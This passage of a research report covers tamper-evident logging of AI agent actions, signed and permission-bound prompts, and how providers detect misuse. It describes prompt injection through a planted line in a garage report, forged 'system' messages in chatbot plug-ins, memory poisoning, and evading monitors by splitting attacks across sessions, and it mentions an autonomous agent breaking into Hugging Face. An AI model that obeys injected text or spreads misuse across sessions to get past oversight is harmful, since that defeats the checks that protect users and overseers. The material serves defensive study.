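An owner can also cheat by keeping two logs. Suppose the insurer's two versions agree until the morning of the leak. The version for the customer's lawyers then records that the handler approved the message, while the version for the handler's union records that the approval screen failed and the software sent the message by itself. Each version has correct hashes and a valid root, and the insurer can produce any proof that either group asks for, so neither group could detect the split by examining only its own version.

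But the two roots differ, so the lawyers and the union can discover the split by comparing them. If the insurer signed both roots for the same point in the log, the signatures are evidence of cheating. Crosby and Wallach suggest two ways to make sure this comparison happens. Auditors can share the roots they receive with one another, or the owner can publish each root where everyone sees the same value.

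A witness is an independent party that keeps or countersigns the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's open-source recorder for AI agents, whose witness needs to store only the number of records and the hash of the last one. A witness run by the operator does not help a customer, since the operator could change both copies. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service. If operators pay for it, customers would have reason to question its independence.

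Witnesses to a log are more reliable when their interests are opposed. In Du and Chen's design, the machine vendor, software supplier, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same root, so a rewrite would need organisations that may be blaming one another to cooperate. Schneier and Kelsey suggest an arrangement that needs fewer resources, in which several logging machines regularly write one another's latest hashes into their own logs, so an intruder would have to take over several machines to alter one machine's log without being detected.

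Anchoring means publishing a hash where its owner cannot later change it. The owner could use a timestamping service, a shared code repository or a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain.

### What remains open between two publications

Suppose the insurer publishes its latest hash every ten minutes, at 10:00, 10:10 and so on. The seven records of the leak run from 10:02:11 to 10:02:44.

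If hashes are published every ten minutes and a dishonest administrator starts work at 10:07, the latest published hash protects only the records written up to 10:00. The administrator can rewrite all seven records written since then and recompute their hashes, so that the hash published at 10:10 matches the false version. At 10:12 the administrator can no longer do this unnoticed, because the hash published at 10:10 covers the true records. Only records written after 10:10 can still be rewritten unnoticed. If the log gains one record per second, there are never more than 600 such records.

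Anchoring therefore protects well against a cover-up that begins a week later, when the customer complains, but poorly against someone who plans the leak and the false records together, because they can have the forgery ready before the next publication. Replacing keys adds some protection against an outside intruder, who cannot forge tags for records written before the break-in, but an administrator who has the starting key can.

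The regular schedule also provides evidence. If no hash appears at 10:10, someone should ask why, since every minute of delay leaves more records open to alteration. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator might delay on purpose, and that an outsider must watch for missing publications to catch this.

### A test of all the layers together

Agent Flight Recorder, the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring. It intercepts an agent's tool calls and records each one. The records contain mostly the same information as those in the claims case, including policy checks, approvals and the sources the agent used, and they add what each action changed. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

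In the standard set-up, every 100 records form a Merkle tree with root *Mₜ*, and the software links each tree to the previous ones:

*Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)*

The only data the system publishes on a public blockchain are the 32-byte value *Rₜ* and a pointer to the previous value. If someone removes a whole batch of records, the next batch's pointer will not match the value before it. The full contents can stay encrypted in a separate store, with a different key for each record, so an auditor investigating three events needs only three keys.

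The main tests used simulated agents that made up to 10,000 tool calls each. The researchers also replayed five real runs of a programming agent, with 38 events in total, to check the overhead. To test detection, they tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten places, including the last two.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
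| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a split history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain scored 90% because it missed one place out of ten, the last record. The Merkle trees covered that record too because the recorder had already stored the final batch's hashes when it sealed the batch.

These percentages do not estimate how often the system would catch a real attacker. The chain scored 90% only because the simulated attacker left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recomputed them would have evaded the chain every time. Doing so in effect writes a second history, and only anchoring exposed second histories. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that detecting whether the newest records were removed after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

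The overhead was small. A typical event took 47.6 microseconds to record, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, an increase of about 27. The paper gives the added time as about 48 microseconds, but that is the total recording time. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. When a batch closed, preparing the publication took about 30 milliseconds, which few users of a language model would notice.

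The cost of anchoring depends much more on the choice of blockchain. These are the projected costs of protecting 100,000 records if an agent produces one per second:

| Records per publication | Longest time a record stays open | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

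At the same rates, publishing every ten minutes would cost about $1,150 on Ethereum or 38 cents on the cheaper network. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices, so actual costs will vary.

Many organisations do not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a neutral intermediary. If the parties have agreed on one, a timestamping service or a shared transparency log may be simpler and cheaper. The researchers did not test those alternatives against their own system.

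The structured records also made searching easier. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 events, only one of which was correct, while a search of the structured fields returned just that one. The researchers planted the failure and chose the searches themselves, so an investigator facing an unfamiliar incident will probably get less precise results.

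### Transcripts when neither side trusts the other

Chat records have already been used as evidence in court. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026; cited by Du and Chen) mentions a criminal case, *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs submitted conversations as evidence against the provider. But a user can forge a screenshot or edit an exported chat, and a provider can change the records on its own servers. According to *VCT*, courts have had to rely on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody tampered with the provider's logs.

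Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT) records AI conversations in three layers rather than a single hash chain, because users regenerate answers, edit old questions and delete whole chats. Each record contains a question, its answer, the model settings, details of any uploaded files, and the time. The records form hash chains, which branch when the user edits a question or asks for another answer. The latest hash of each branch goes into a Merkle tree for the conversation, and the root of each conversation's tree goes into a second tree for the account.

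The user's device and the provider both sign the account's root, so the provider cannot insert an incriminating question into an old chat without the user's signature on a new root. The user also cannot credibly deny a conversation that a signed root covers. If the user deletes a chat, the software replaces the chat's root with a hash of the old root, the time and a deletion mark, so the account still contains evidence that the chat existed.

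A provider might show one version of the account's history to the user's phone and another to their laptop. To detect this, the devices exchange their latest signed roots over an encrypted connection. Ordinary branches do not cause an alarm, because they appear in the same account tree on both devices. Two conflicting roots with valid signatures are evidence that the provider showed the devices different histories.

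When a user shares exchanges, VCT puts the chosen ones into a separate chain, which both sides sign. The recipient can then tell whether anyone has changed, reordered or removed part of the shared package. But the user chooses what goes into the package, so they could share a harmless exchange and leave out the threat that came before it. A court that wants the whole conversation has to ask for proof against the account's root.

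Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on accounts with up to 100 conversations and 500 exchanges, and it passed all their tampering tests. With 20 conversations and realistic texts of about 21 KB per exchange, most updates took around 9 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 58 milliseconds. The security data added 0.9% to storage. With placeholder texts of 41 bytes, it took up about three times as much space as the text, so the overhead depends heavily on how much people write. The timings exclude the network, the model and permanent storage.

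The paper is inconsistent about how hostile the two sides may be. Its threat model allows both to break the protocol, while its limitations section says the security analysis assumes that participants follow it but may snoop. The paper also leaves out the recovery of stolen keys, although a double signature obtained by a thief would make the victim's denial less believable. Finally, a misuser who takes the model's answer and never signs the new root would leave the provider with only its own record.

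No common standard for such transcripts exists yet. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) is a draft on making records of agents' conversations verifiable, but the cited version expired on 29 August 2026.

### When an honest log fails the check

A log can fail a check even if no one has tampered with it. The waxseal documentation describes a production system whose developers added fields to the hashed part of each record without marking the new format. The software then applied the new rule to old records, and all of them failed. In August 2026, developers accidentally released a database change in a memory tool for agents. When they went back to the earlier version, it would not open the newer database, and they could get past the error only by switching off the safety check entirely.

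The waxseal software stores a format identifier with each record. If it does not recognise the format, it reports the record as "unverifiable", separately from records that someone has altered. Investigators should treat the two results differently, but they should not ignore unverifiable records, since a tamperer might deliberately cause a format error to avoid a clear alarm.

Two programs may write the same data with the fields in a different order or the numbers in a different style, and the hashes will not match. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by using a format that allows only one way to write each record. Two processes that append a record at the same moment can accidentally split a chain, so waxseal lets only one process write at a time.

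Timestamps can be wrong even if nobody has altered the log. A hash chain protects whatever time the machine recorded, even if its clock was an hour slow. Anchoring helps a little, because it shows that a record existed before its hash was published. A simple counter is safer than a clock for tracking the order of events, and Agent Flight Recorder uses one. In VCT, a device rejects some late-arriving records if their timestamps suggest that the provider withheld them earlier, so a phone with a slow clock could make an honest provider appear to have withheld records.

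If the insurer loses the starting key of a log with replaced keys, nobody can verify the tags, and even an honest log is no better than a bare chain. Losing the records themselves is worse, because nobody could reconstruct them from a hash on a blockchain, which would show only that the insurer had committed to something. Kuan told Help Net Security that the AI company Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the logs of an autonomous agent that broke into it in July 2026 and took about 17,600 actions over five days.

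The checking software can have flaws too. In 2023 three vulnerabilities came to light in the sealing feature of journald, a logging service on many Linux computers. Waxseal's developer learned from them to tie each seal to the position of its record and to recompute the hashes from the records instead of relying on stored ones.

### Events that nobody wrote down

None of these methods can detect an event that nobody recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. Waxseal counts known failed writes, and reports "not measured" instead of zero when it has no count. But if the claims assistant sends the bank details with a script that bypasses the recorder, the hash published at 10:10 will still match the log, even though the log omits the message.

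## How can the text a model receives be checked for tampering?

A tamper-evident log cannot reveal changes made to a text before it was recorded. If someone rewrites the claims handler's question before the recorder copies it, the hashes protect the rewritten version. To catch the forgery, software has to compare the text with something the forger could not change, such as an earlier fingerprint, a second copy or a signature. To prevent harm as well as discover it, the software has to make this comparison before the model runs.

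### A check for each part of the context

| Part of the context | How someone could change it | Matching check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An employee edits the standing instructions | Compare its hash with that of the approved version |
| Conversation history | The caller invents or rewrites earlier turns | Use a copy held on the server, or have the server sign each turn |
| Retrieved documents | Someone swaps a file or slips in a new one | Check the source's signature, or look the source up in a register |
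| Tool results | Software on the way alters an answer or resends an old one | Have the tool sign its answer along with the request's identifier |
| Stored memory | Someone edits a note, or gets the model to write a false one | Hash each note, and record who or what caused it |

The system prompt is the easiest part to check, because it changes rarely and somebody should have approved it. Software can hash the prompt before sending it and block the request if the hash is not on a list of approved hashes. If the prompt has variable parts, such as the date, the software can hash the fixed template and check the inserted values separately. An employee who can edit both the prompt and the list can still get an unauthorised edit past this check, so the list should be controlled by someone who cannot edit prompts. In 2025, someone made an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok.

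Conversation history is riskier because the caller often supplies it. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plug-ins that website owners use to add chatbots to their sites. Eight, used on about 8,000 websites, accepted the history from the visitor's browser without checking it. A visitor could invent earlier chatbot replies and, with seven of the eight, add messages labelled "system". In tests on commercial models of the time, such forged messages got the chatbot to do unauthorised work, such as writing code, in 25–100% of cases, compared with 0–25% when attackers could write only as users.

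The owners' dashboards showed no sign of these forgeries. For three of the eight plug-ins, an owner could have found the forged messages in the model provider's log, but would have needed a reason to look there. Kaya and colleagues recommend keeping the history on the server or signing each message with a secret that only the server holds. After they reported the flaw, the most widely used plug-in was fixed. The second most widely used stayed vulnerable but began logging a warning when it detected a forgery.

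Some model providers now check part of the history. Claude models write out reasoning before they answer, and the API returns it to the caller as an encrypted "thinking block". AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes a signature field that confirms that Claude generated a returned block. Anthropic also checks that the block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and the API returns an error if they differ. This check is meant to stop illicit distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's output. Google's *Thought signatures* sets a similar rule for Gemini 3 models, under which a request during tool use fails if the signature is missing.

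A caller can still rewrite the conversation despite these checks, but loses the earlier reasoning. Developers can ask Anthropic to remove the thinking blocks from a modified request, which then succeeds.

Retrieved documents can be checked against a record of where each one came from. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, ran ten scenarios with planted passages. An undefended model adopted the false claim in seven of them, and in none once software rejected passages that had no source record. This works against an attacker who adds their own document, but not one who writes on a page from an already accepted source. Fifteen of the chatbot plug-ins could copy text from the website they served, including customers' reviews. Of 100 online shops that Kaya and colleagues sampled, 13 had chatbots that repeated details from reviews. The shop's signature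 on such a page would be valid even if the page included a malicious review.

A tool's signature has to cover the request as well as the answer. Otherwise, someone could reuse a genuine "policy active" result from March to answer a question about whether the policy is active in June. Software should also look for text in the answer that imitates a role label, such as "system". Giovanny and colleagues' check caught all 60 forged labels in their test and flagged none of 60 clean records.

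A hash alone is not enough to check an assistant's memory. In the leak of the bank details, the assistant saved the note "Use this address for this garage in future". Its hash will always match, because the note is exactly what the assistant stored. A record that the garage's report prompted the note is more useful, since staff can then find and delete everything that came from that report. Hashes do help when notes pass between agents. Giovanny and colleagues altered 40 such notes, half in transit and half in the receiving agent's store, and the check on arrival detected every one.

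In tests, the hash check on conversation history detected all 252 changes to stored conversations, across two models, and raised no alarm in 600 unaltered sessions. But when the attacker also replaced the stored hash, the check detected none of 20 changes. To catch this, as with a bare hash chain, the defender needs a secret key or a copy of the hash that the attacker cannot reach.

Perfect detection prevented little harm in this experiment because the two models used to measure harm adopted the false statement in only 0.1% to 5.6% of responses even without a defence. Forged system messages worked far more often in the chatbot study, so the value of the check depends on what an attacker can forge.

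### A signed conversation, step by step

The insurer could combine these checks in a gateway, a program through which every request to the model has to pass. Each source of text gets its own private key. The sign-in service signs what the handler types, the document store signs files, and a prompt service signs the approved system prompt. The gateway has the matching public keys. For each segment of the context, the source computes

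*σ = Sign(session ‖ position ‖ source ‖ time ‖ H(text))*

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins the fields. The join has to be unambiguous. If the software simply ran the digits together, session 5, position 81 would look the same as session 58, position 1, so each field needs a fixed length or a clear separator.

An invented session 58 contains four segments:

| Position | Source | Time | Text |
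|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt service | 10:02:11 | "Discuss only claims." |
| 2 | Handler 204 | 10:02:11 | "Pay the garage's bill." |
| 3 | Document store | 10:02:13 | The garage's bill, for £640 |
| 4 | Handler 204 | 10:02:40 | "Stop. Wait for the second quote." |

Before the model runs, the gateway hashes each text again, checks each signature, and compares the session, position and time with its own record of the conversation.

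| What someone does | What the gateway detects |
|---|---|
| Changes £640 to £6,400 | The bill's hash differs from the signed one |
| Inserts "Pay the garage's bill" from yesterday's session | The signature is genuine, but it covers session 57 |
| Swaps segments 2 and 4, so that the last instruction is to pay | The signatures are genuine, but the positions are wrong |
| Relabels the garage's text as the handler's | The handler's public key does not fit the signature |
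| Drops segment 4 | Nothing, unless the gateway has noted that there were four segments |

The replay and the swap both use genuine signatures. They fail only because the session and the position are part of the signed data, so the attacker cannot edit them. The time is a second defence in case a restart makes the system reuse session numbers. The dropped segment, like a truncated log, can be detected by keeping a count where the attacker cannot reach it.

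The gateway also must send the model exactly the bytes it checked. If the application adds a template or trims a long document afterwards, the check no longer covers what the model receives.

### From a failed check to an alert

When a segment fails its check, the gateway should stop the request and add a record to the audit trail. For the altered bill, that record would contain the time, session 58, segment 3, the claimed source, the expected and received hashes, the action taken, and a link to the handler's request. An alert rule then sends the record to a person. The gateway should also record successful checks, so that an investigator can tell a context that passed from one that nobody checked.

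A system that detects tampering can repair the conversation instead of blocking it. Giovanny and colleagues' software discards the altered history, restores the last clean version and lets the conversation continue. It logs which check reacted first, the time and a hash of the restored text. The user hardly notices, but the discarded text is the best evidence of what the attacker wanted, so an organisation looking for misuse should keep it in a restricted store.

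Most alerts will probably have innocent causes. For example, if a new system prompt goes live before its hash is on the approved list, every session fails the check from that minute onwards. It looks much more like probing if a single visitor's requests fail eleven times in an hour, each with a differently worded system message. The alert rule can separate these cases if it groups failures by account, source and recent software change.

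### Hashes in the prompt itself

Several published designs build such checks into the model's input. In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a security layer for AI agents. One of its five parts is the "authenticated prompt". Software computes a hash, such as 7c3d0c6d, from a prompt's origin, content and other details, and places it in the tags around the text. If the hash does not match, the application can reject the prompt and switch on full logging for that request. It can also raise an alert when the system prompt changes.

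The description compares the mechanism to signing requests with a secret key and allows for a signature on each request, but it does not mention a key when explaining how software computes the "integrity hashes". Without a key, anyone who can alter the text can compute a new hash for it. The hash in the example also has only eight hexadecimal characters, which allow about 4.3 billion values, few enough for an ordinary computer to search for a second text with the same unkeyed hash. The example may show a shortened value, but an implementer would have to guess whether it does.

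The other parts of A2AS are certificates that limit what an agent may do, tags that mark untrusted text, written security instructions to the model, and written policies. The last two work only if the model follows them, and Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret them differently and that small models may be unable to follow them. In their example of an invoice with hidden instructions, the authenticated prompt only creates a record for later investigation, so the other four parts have to stop the payment.

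*A2AS* contains no proof, test set or measured results, although it states that its written defences significantly reduce successful attacks. Its contributors list affiliations with companies including AWS, Google, Meta and JPMorganChase. Both lead authors list Wallarm, a security vendor that says it played an instrumental role in developing the framework and is "spearheading its adoption". Wallarm therefore has a commercial interest in the design's success.

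### Signatures tied to permissions

A signature on a prompt does not limit what the prompt can ask for. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, therefore attach a set of permissions to each one. An authenticated prompt in their system is

*P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)*

where *σ* is the agent's signature over the other fields. When an agent turns the request "analyze quarterly sales data" into a narrower task, such as a search of one report, the new prompt carries the identifier, text and signature of its parent and of the user's original request.

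The policy has three parts: allowed resources *A*, denied resources *D* and constraints *C*, such as read-only access. A new prompt gets its policy by combining its parent's with those of the tool and the organisation:

*A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)*

*D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation)*

The child may use a resource only if all three policies allow it and none denies it. The strictest version of each constraint applies. If the handler's request allows claims files and the payments system, but the mail tool's policy allows only claims files, a prompt that goes through the mail tool loses access to the payments system, and no later prompt in that chain can regain it.

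Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about this arrangement. Permissions never grow along a chain of prompts, a denied resource stays denied, the chain has a maximum length, and no descendant can reach anything that the original request denied. The proofs are short because the theorems follow almost directly from the definitions. The theorems hold however an attacker words an instruction, provided that every action passes through an enforcement point and that the attacker cannot break the cryptography or compromise either the central register of agents or the model's provider.

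A second structure protects the agent's working state. Each context belongs to one user or agent, and a sequence number lets the software reject old requests. After each operation the software adds the request's signature *σ* and the result to a hash chain:

*Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)*

The context can also hold proofs that earlier steps took place. An agent might have to show that it has anonymised customer data before using it.

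In the example of the leaked bank details, the planted line in the garage's report leads the model to propose a message to the strange address. The agent's software then signs this new prompt with the agent's valid key, and the hash of the context includes the report, with the planted line, as a properly authorised result. Both cryptographic checks therefore pass, and the policy stops the leak only if the insurer has restricted messages to addresses on file.

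Rajagopalan and Rao call writing policies their biggest limitation, and one of their examples illustrates it. The policy denies anything that matches "\*credential\*", and they report that this blocks the file "cred.txt". Under the usual rules for asterisks, the pattern matches only names that contain "credential" in full, so the policy would not block this file.

Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection, no false positives and 1.8% overhead. They present one representative attack for each of six categories, which they call exhaustive, and withhold the full evaluation until the paper is accepted. An optional check guards against reworded requests that drift from the user's purpose by having a model score how far the current operation has moved from the original one. One table calls this check advisory, while another lists its guarantee as cryptographic, but a similarity score cannot provide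 a cryptographic guarantee. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the design extends the MACAW platform, so favourable results could help sell the product. Rao is affiliated with ROOST.tools.

### Limits on what each token can read

Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, moves the barrier into the model. His design, Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), gives every token one of five trust levels. From highest to lowest, they are system, user, tool, document and web. A message authentication code binds the token to its level and position:

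*tagᵢ = HMAC(K, xᵢ ‖ Tᵢ ‖ i)*

Here *xᵢ* is the token, *Tᵢ* its trust level, *i* its position and *K* a secret key. If someone relabels web text as a system instruction, the tag fails verification and the software ends the request. Gupta assumes the attacker controls only user text and text at lower trust levels, and cannot access the servers or the key.

CIV then changes attention, the step in which a model decides how much each token draws on others. For some pairs of tokens it sets the attention score to minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero. Gupta's main theorem is that the internal state at a high-trust token does not depend on any lower-trust token. If *p* has lower trust than *q*, then

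*∂H(q) / ∂e(p) = 0*

where *H(q)* is the model's final internal state at *q* and *e(p)* is its input at *p*.

However, the formula printed for the barrier blocks the opposite direction. It stops tokens from reading higher-trust text, which may protect secrets, but it lets high-trust tokens read low-trust text, which is the influence the theorem rules out. Unless the released code reverses the formula, the proof does not apply to the system.

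Reversing CIV's barrier would not by itself prevent prompt injection. These models read from left to right, so even in an ordinary model, the internal state at an opening system prompt doesn't depend on the user's later words. Prompt injection still works because the answer comes after both and draws on both. CIV gives each generated token the lowest trust level in the text before it, and a token may always read text of its own level, so the answer can still read the attacker's words whichever way the barrier faces. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) makes the same criticism, that CIV "keeps generation reading untrusted text".

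Gupta tested CIV on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with 100 attack prompts he had collected and 246 from an earlier survey. Without a defence, 54% of the first set and 48% of the second succeeded. With CIV none did, while three existing filters let through between 16% and 28%. CIV rejected no harmless tasks across ten categories, and 93.1% of the output tokens matched those of the unprotected model. Response time rose from about 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

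Given the formula, the zero needs an explanation. The answers may have been generated without access to the system prompt, which would have prevented them from revealing it but also from following its instructions. Gupta, who lists no company affiliation, has released the code, so other researchers could check this. No outside group appears to have tested any of the three designs.

### What a perfect score on chosen attacks is worth

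Rajagopalan and Rao's 100% and Gupta's 0% both come from lists of attacks that the designers had chosen. Even if such a list were a random sample, a perfect score would leave room for failure. When a defence stops all of *n* random attacks, its true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as roughly

*3 / n*

For Gupta's 346 prompts, that upper limit is about 0.9%. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about an 82% chance of getting through at least once. The approximation is poor for very small samples. For six attacks, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 39%.

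Real attackers study a defence and look for what it misses, rather than sampling at random. Giovanny and colleagues tested two filters for instructions that order the model to accept a false statement. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both cut acceptance to zero in 330 responses, so a test with only this wording would have shown complete success. When the researchers instead presented the false statement as an accepted fact, without brackets or commanding words, the model accepted it in 48.6% of responses with no defence, and in 49.5% and 47.7% with the filters.

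Unlike a test, a proof covers every case that meets its conditions. The hash check, for example, catches any change to the stored text, including changes nobody has thought of, as long as the attacker cannot replace the stored hash. The guarantee is lost if the conditions do not hold. *Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026) re-examines an earlier system by the same author for approving agents' actions. The system had wrongly approved no actions on its benchmark, but that result depended on a map of causes and effects being correct, and the system did not check the map.

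A test can also hide a defence's failures by including only the kinds of attack that defence catches. In Giovanny and colleagues' comparison, the hash, signature and ledger checks caught every change to the history but none of the direct orders in the current prompt. Four older defences against prompt injection caught all the direct orders but only 10% of the changes to the history, and they raised false alarms in 35–50% of harmless sessions.

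### Genuine messages can still be false

The garage's report passes every check in this section if the garage wrote the planted line before filing it. A valid signature shows that someone with the source's key signed these exact words, but not that the words are true, that the signer meant well, or that the signer was entitled to use the key. For example, a user can lie about why they want an answer and sign that message with their own key.

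Giovanny and colleagues state as a formal result that software can correctly store and sign a false statement. They add that someone with permission to write to the store can introduce falsehoods without tampering with anything. The defence against such insiders is administrative and consists of controlling the keys and later reviewing who wrote what.

A model can also draw a false conclusion from text that has not been tampered with. The researchers split a false claim into small statements that were each harmless alone and properly recorded. The checks flagged none of the 120 sessions of this attack and a related one that used forged reasoning. Gemini adopted the false claim in 19.5% of responses when given three fragments, 30.0% when given six, and 34.1% when given ten. The forged reasoning never worked, so an attack can pass the checks and still fail. But a check that examines each segment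 separately cannot detect what the segments imply together.

Signatures still help investigators of misuse by narrowing down the suspects. If the document store signed the report the day it arrived and the signature still matches, nobody altered the report inside the insurer after that unless they had the store's key. The investigator can then turn to the garage, or to whoever sent the report in the garage's name.

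### Can a model confirm that its messages are genuine?

All these checks run in software that the deployer or provider controls, and Giovanny and colleagues explicitly exclude the case where the software's operator is dishonest. Whether a model could detect tampering by the people who run it is a separate question.

An assistant may keep notes about its conversations with a user and read them in later sessions. If the user can edit the notes, the assistant has no firm reason to treat them as its own. Signing the notes doesn't help if the user holds the key. The assistant would need a key that it can use in every session and that the user can never extract, but any key it reads from its context is also visible to whoever assembles that context.

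One way around this is to spread the keys among several outsiders. If five people hold keys and a note needs three signatures, a forger has to win over three of them. The arrangement is stronger if the holders share little that would make it easy to conspire, such as an employer or a language. Using rival organisations to witness a log follows the same reasoning.

Another approach relies on proof of work, a calculation that is expensive to perform but cheap to check. In Bitcoin, computers vary a number in each block of data until the block's hash starts with enough zeros. If the hash has to start with *d* zero bits, this takes on average

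*2ᵈ*

attempts, so 40 zero bits need about 1.1 trillion. Anyone can check the result by computing the hash once. Each block also contains the hash of the one before. To insert a note with a false date from a year ago, a forger would have to redo the work for every block since then, about 52,560 of them at one every ten minutes. The model would not even need to know that it was looking at the real Bitcoin chain. It would need only to confirm that the work was more than any plausible forger could afford.

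The main objection is that whoever controls the context also controls the apparent proof. If the model asks a tool to check a hash, the answer comes back through the same context. The controller can also insert a report that the check succeeded earlier in the context, written in the model's own style. Models may accept this report because they judge the source of a passage largely by how it sounds.

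Defenders of proof of work can answer that the evidence does not depend on who delivers it. Nobody can write down a valid hash with 80 leading zero bits for a given block without finding it first. A model that did the arithmetic itself would need no tool to check the hash, but the calculation is long, a single slip ruins the result, and the model has to write the intermediate steps into its context. A customer who uses a provider's API cannot edit those steps while the model is producing one response. The provider can, and it can also change the model's weights or rerun the request until the model accepts the forgery. The proof may therefore reveal tampering by a user but not by the company that runs the model.

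Even a sound timestamp would prove only that a text existed by a certain date. Someone could timestamp two contradictory notes and later show the model whichever suited them. The model would also need today's date to judge whether the chain reaches the present, and it usually gets the date from its context.

A model cannot rule out that its input is fabricated, just as people cannot rule out that their senses deceive them. People still form reasonable beliefs by asking how difficult and how likely a deception would be, and a model could reasonably give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. But a model has more reason than most people to suspect that a scene is staged, because a single party may write everything it perceives and developers openly invent scenarios to test their models.

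In existing products, the provider's servers do this verification. Anthropic's check on returned thinking blocks makes it harder for a caller to pass off invented reasoning as Claude's own, but it does not protect Claude against changes Anthropic makes.

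## How is misuse found in the records, and how much is missed?

A provider can hold a complete, unaltered record of a fraud without knowing it, because nobody has read that part of the log. Popular services handle far more conversations than any staff could read, so software screens them first and people review only a tiny selection. Conversations the software doesn't flag usually go unread.

### From a flagged request to a ban

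When a fraudster uses a chatbot to invent car insurance claims, the provider may first notice from a single request. A classifier, usually a model much smaller than the chatbot, scores each request or answer for how likely it is to be harmful. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes Constitutional Classifiers++, in which a light model reads each new message with the conversation so far and passes some cases to a heavier one. Providers also use probes, which look for signs of misuse in the chatbot's internal activity instead of its words. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has extended both its classifiers and its probes. On Anthropic's most capable models, software also blocks prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive.

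The fraudster's requests would probably each get a low score, since honest people also ask for invoice templates, so software can add up each account's scores over days or weeks. One garage invoice is weak evidence of fraud, but forty in a fortnight, each with a different customer's name, would move the account up the list.

The fraudster may have several accounts, so software also looks for links between accounts that seem separate, such as shared payment cards, internet addresses, sign-up times and nearly identical prompts. A shared internet address can be misleading, because hundreds of strangers at a university or hotel may use the same one.

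By this point a group of suspect accounts may have produced thousands of conversations, which a model can summarise for an investigator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes two tools for this. Clio, from 2024, groups large numbers of conversations by what people are using the model for. Hierarchical summarisation condenses each conversation and then condenses the summaries. Anthropic's 2026 descriptions of its methods focus instead on classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" for suspicious traffic, software that finds coordination among accounts, and a summary of each suspect account's activity.

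A human investigator then reads the important passages and checks them against outside information, such as whether the garage exists. For hacking cases, Anthropic also gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the person's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for the actual or possible damage. Claude grades the person's technical skill from their prompts and tool use, so any mistake it makes there carries over into the score.

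If the evidence is strong enough, the provider bans the accounts, and it may also warn the victims, the authorities or other providers.

### Why most alerts are false

Providers need all these stages because misuse is rare. A hypothetical service might have 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second stage, such as a larger model that reads the whole conversation, keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

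| | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Kept by the second stage | about 86 | about 100 |

After the first stage, fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. The general formula is

*P = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)*

where *P* is the share of alerts that are true, *π* the share of sessions that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious sessions caught, and *f* the share of harmless sessions flagged. Because *π* is only 0.00001 here, the false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 99% would add four true alerts a day, while halving the false alarms would remove 5,000 false ones.

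If each alert takes an investigator ten minutes, reviewing everything the classifier flags would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. The second stage reduces this to four people, and nearly half of the alerts they review would be for malicious sessions. However, the system then misses about 14 malicious sessions a day instead of 5.

These figures assume that the two stages err independently, which is optimistic. The harmless sessions that a classifier wrongly flags often come from crime novelists, security staff and toxicologists, and a second model may wrongly flag them too. If the second stage kept 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain, and only one alert in thirteen would be true. The two stages are especially likely to share mistakes if they are built on the same model or trained on the same examples.

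### Misuse that no single request reveals

This system would miss some misuse even if it read every request perfectly. The fraudster might ask for an invoice layout in one session, a description of hail damage in another, and a letter disputing a refused claim in a third. Each request is ordinary, and the fraud is visible only when the requests are read together. Stateful detection looks for misuse across many requests, sessions or accounts, so it has to keep some information about earlier ones.

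*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations and used a separate program to divide the operation into small, innocent-looking jobs for Claude. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from different sessions.

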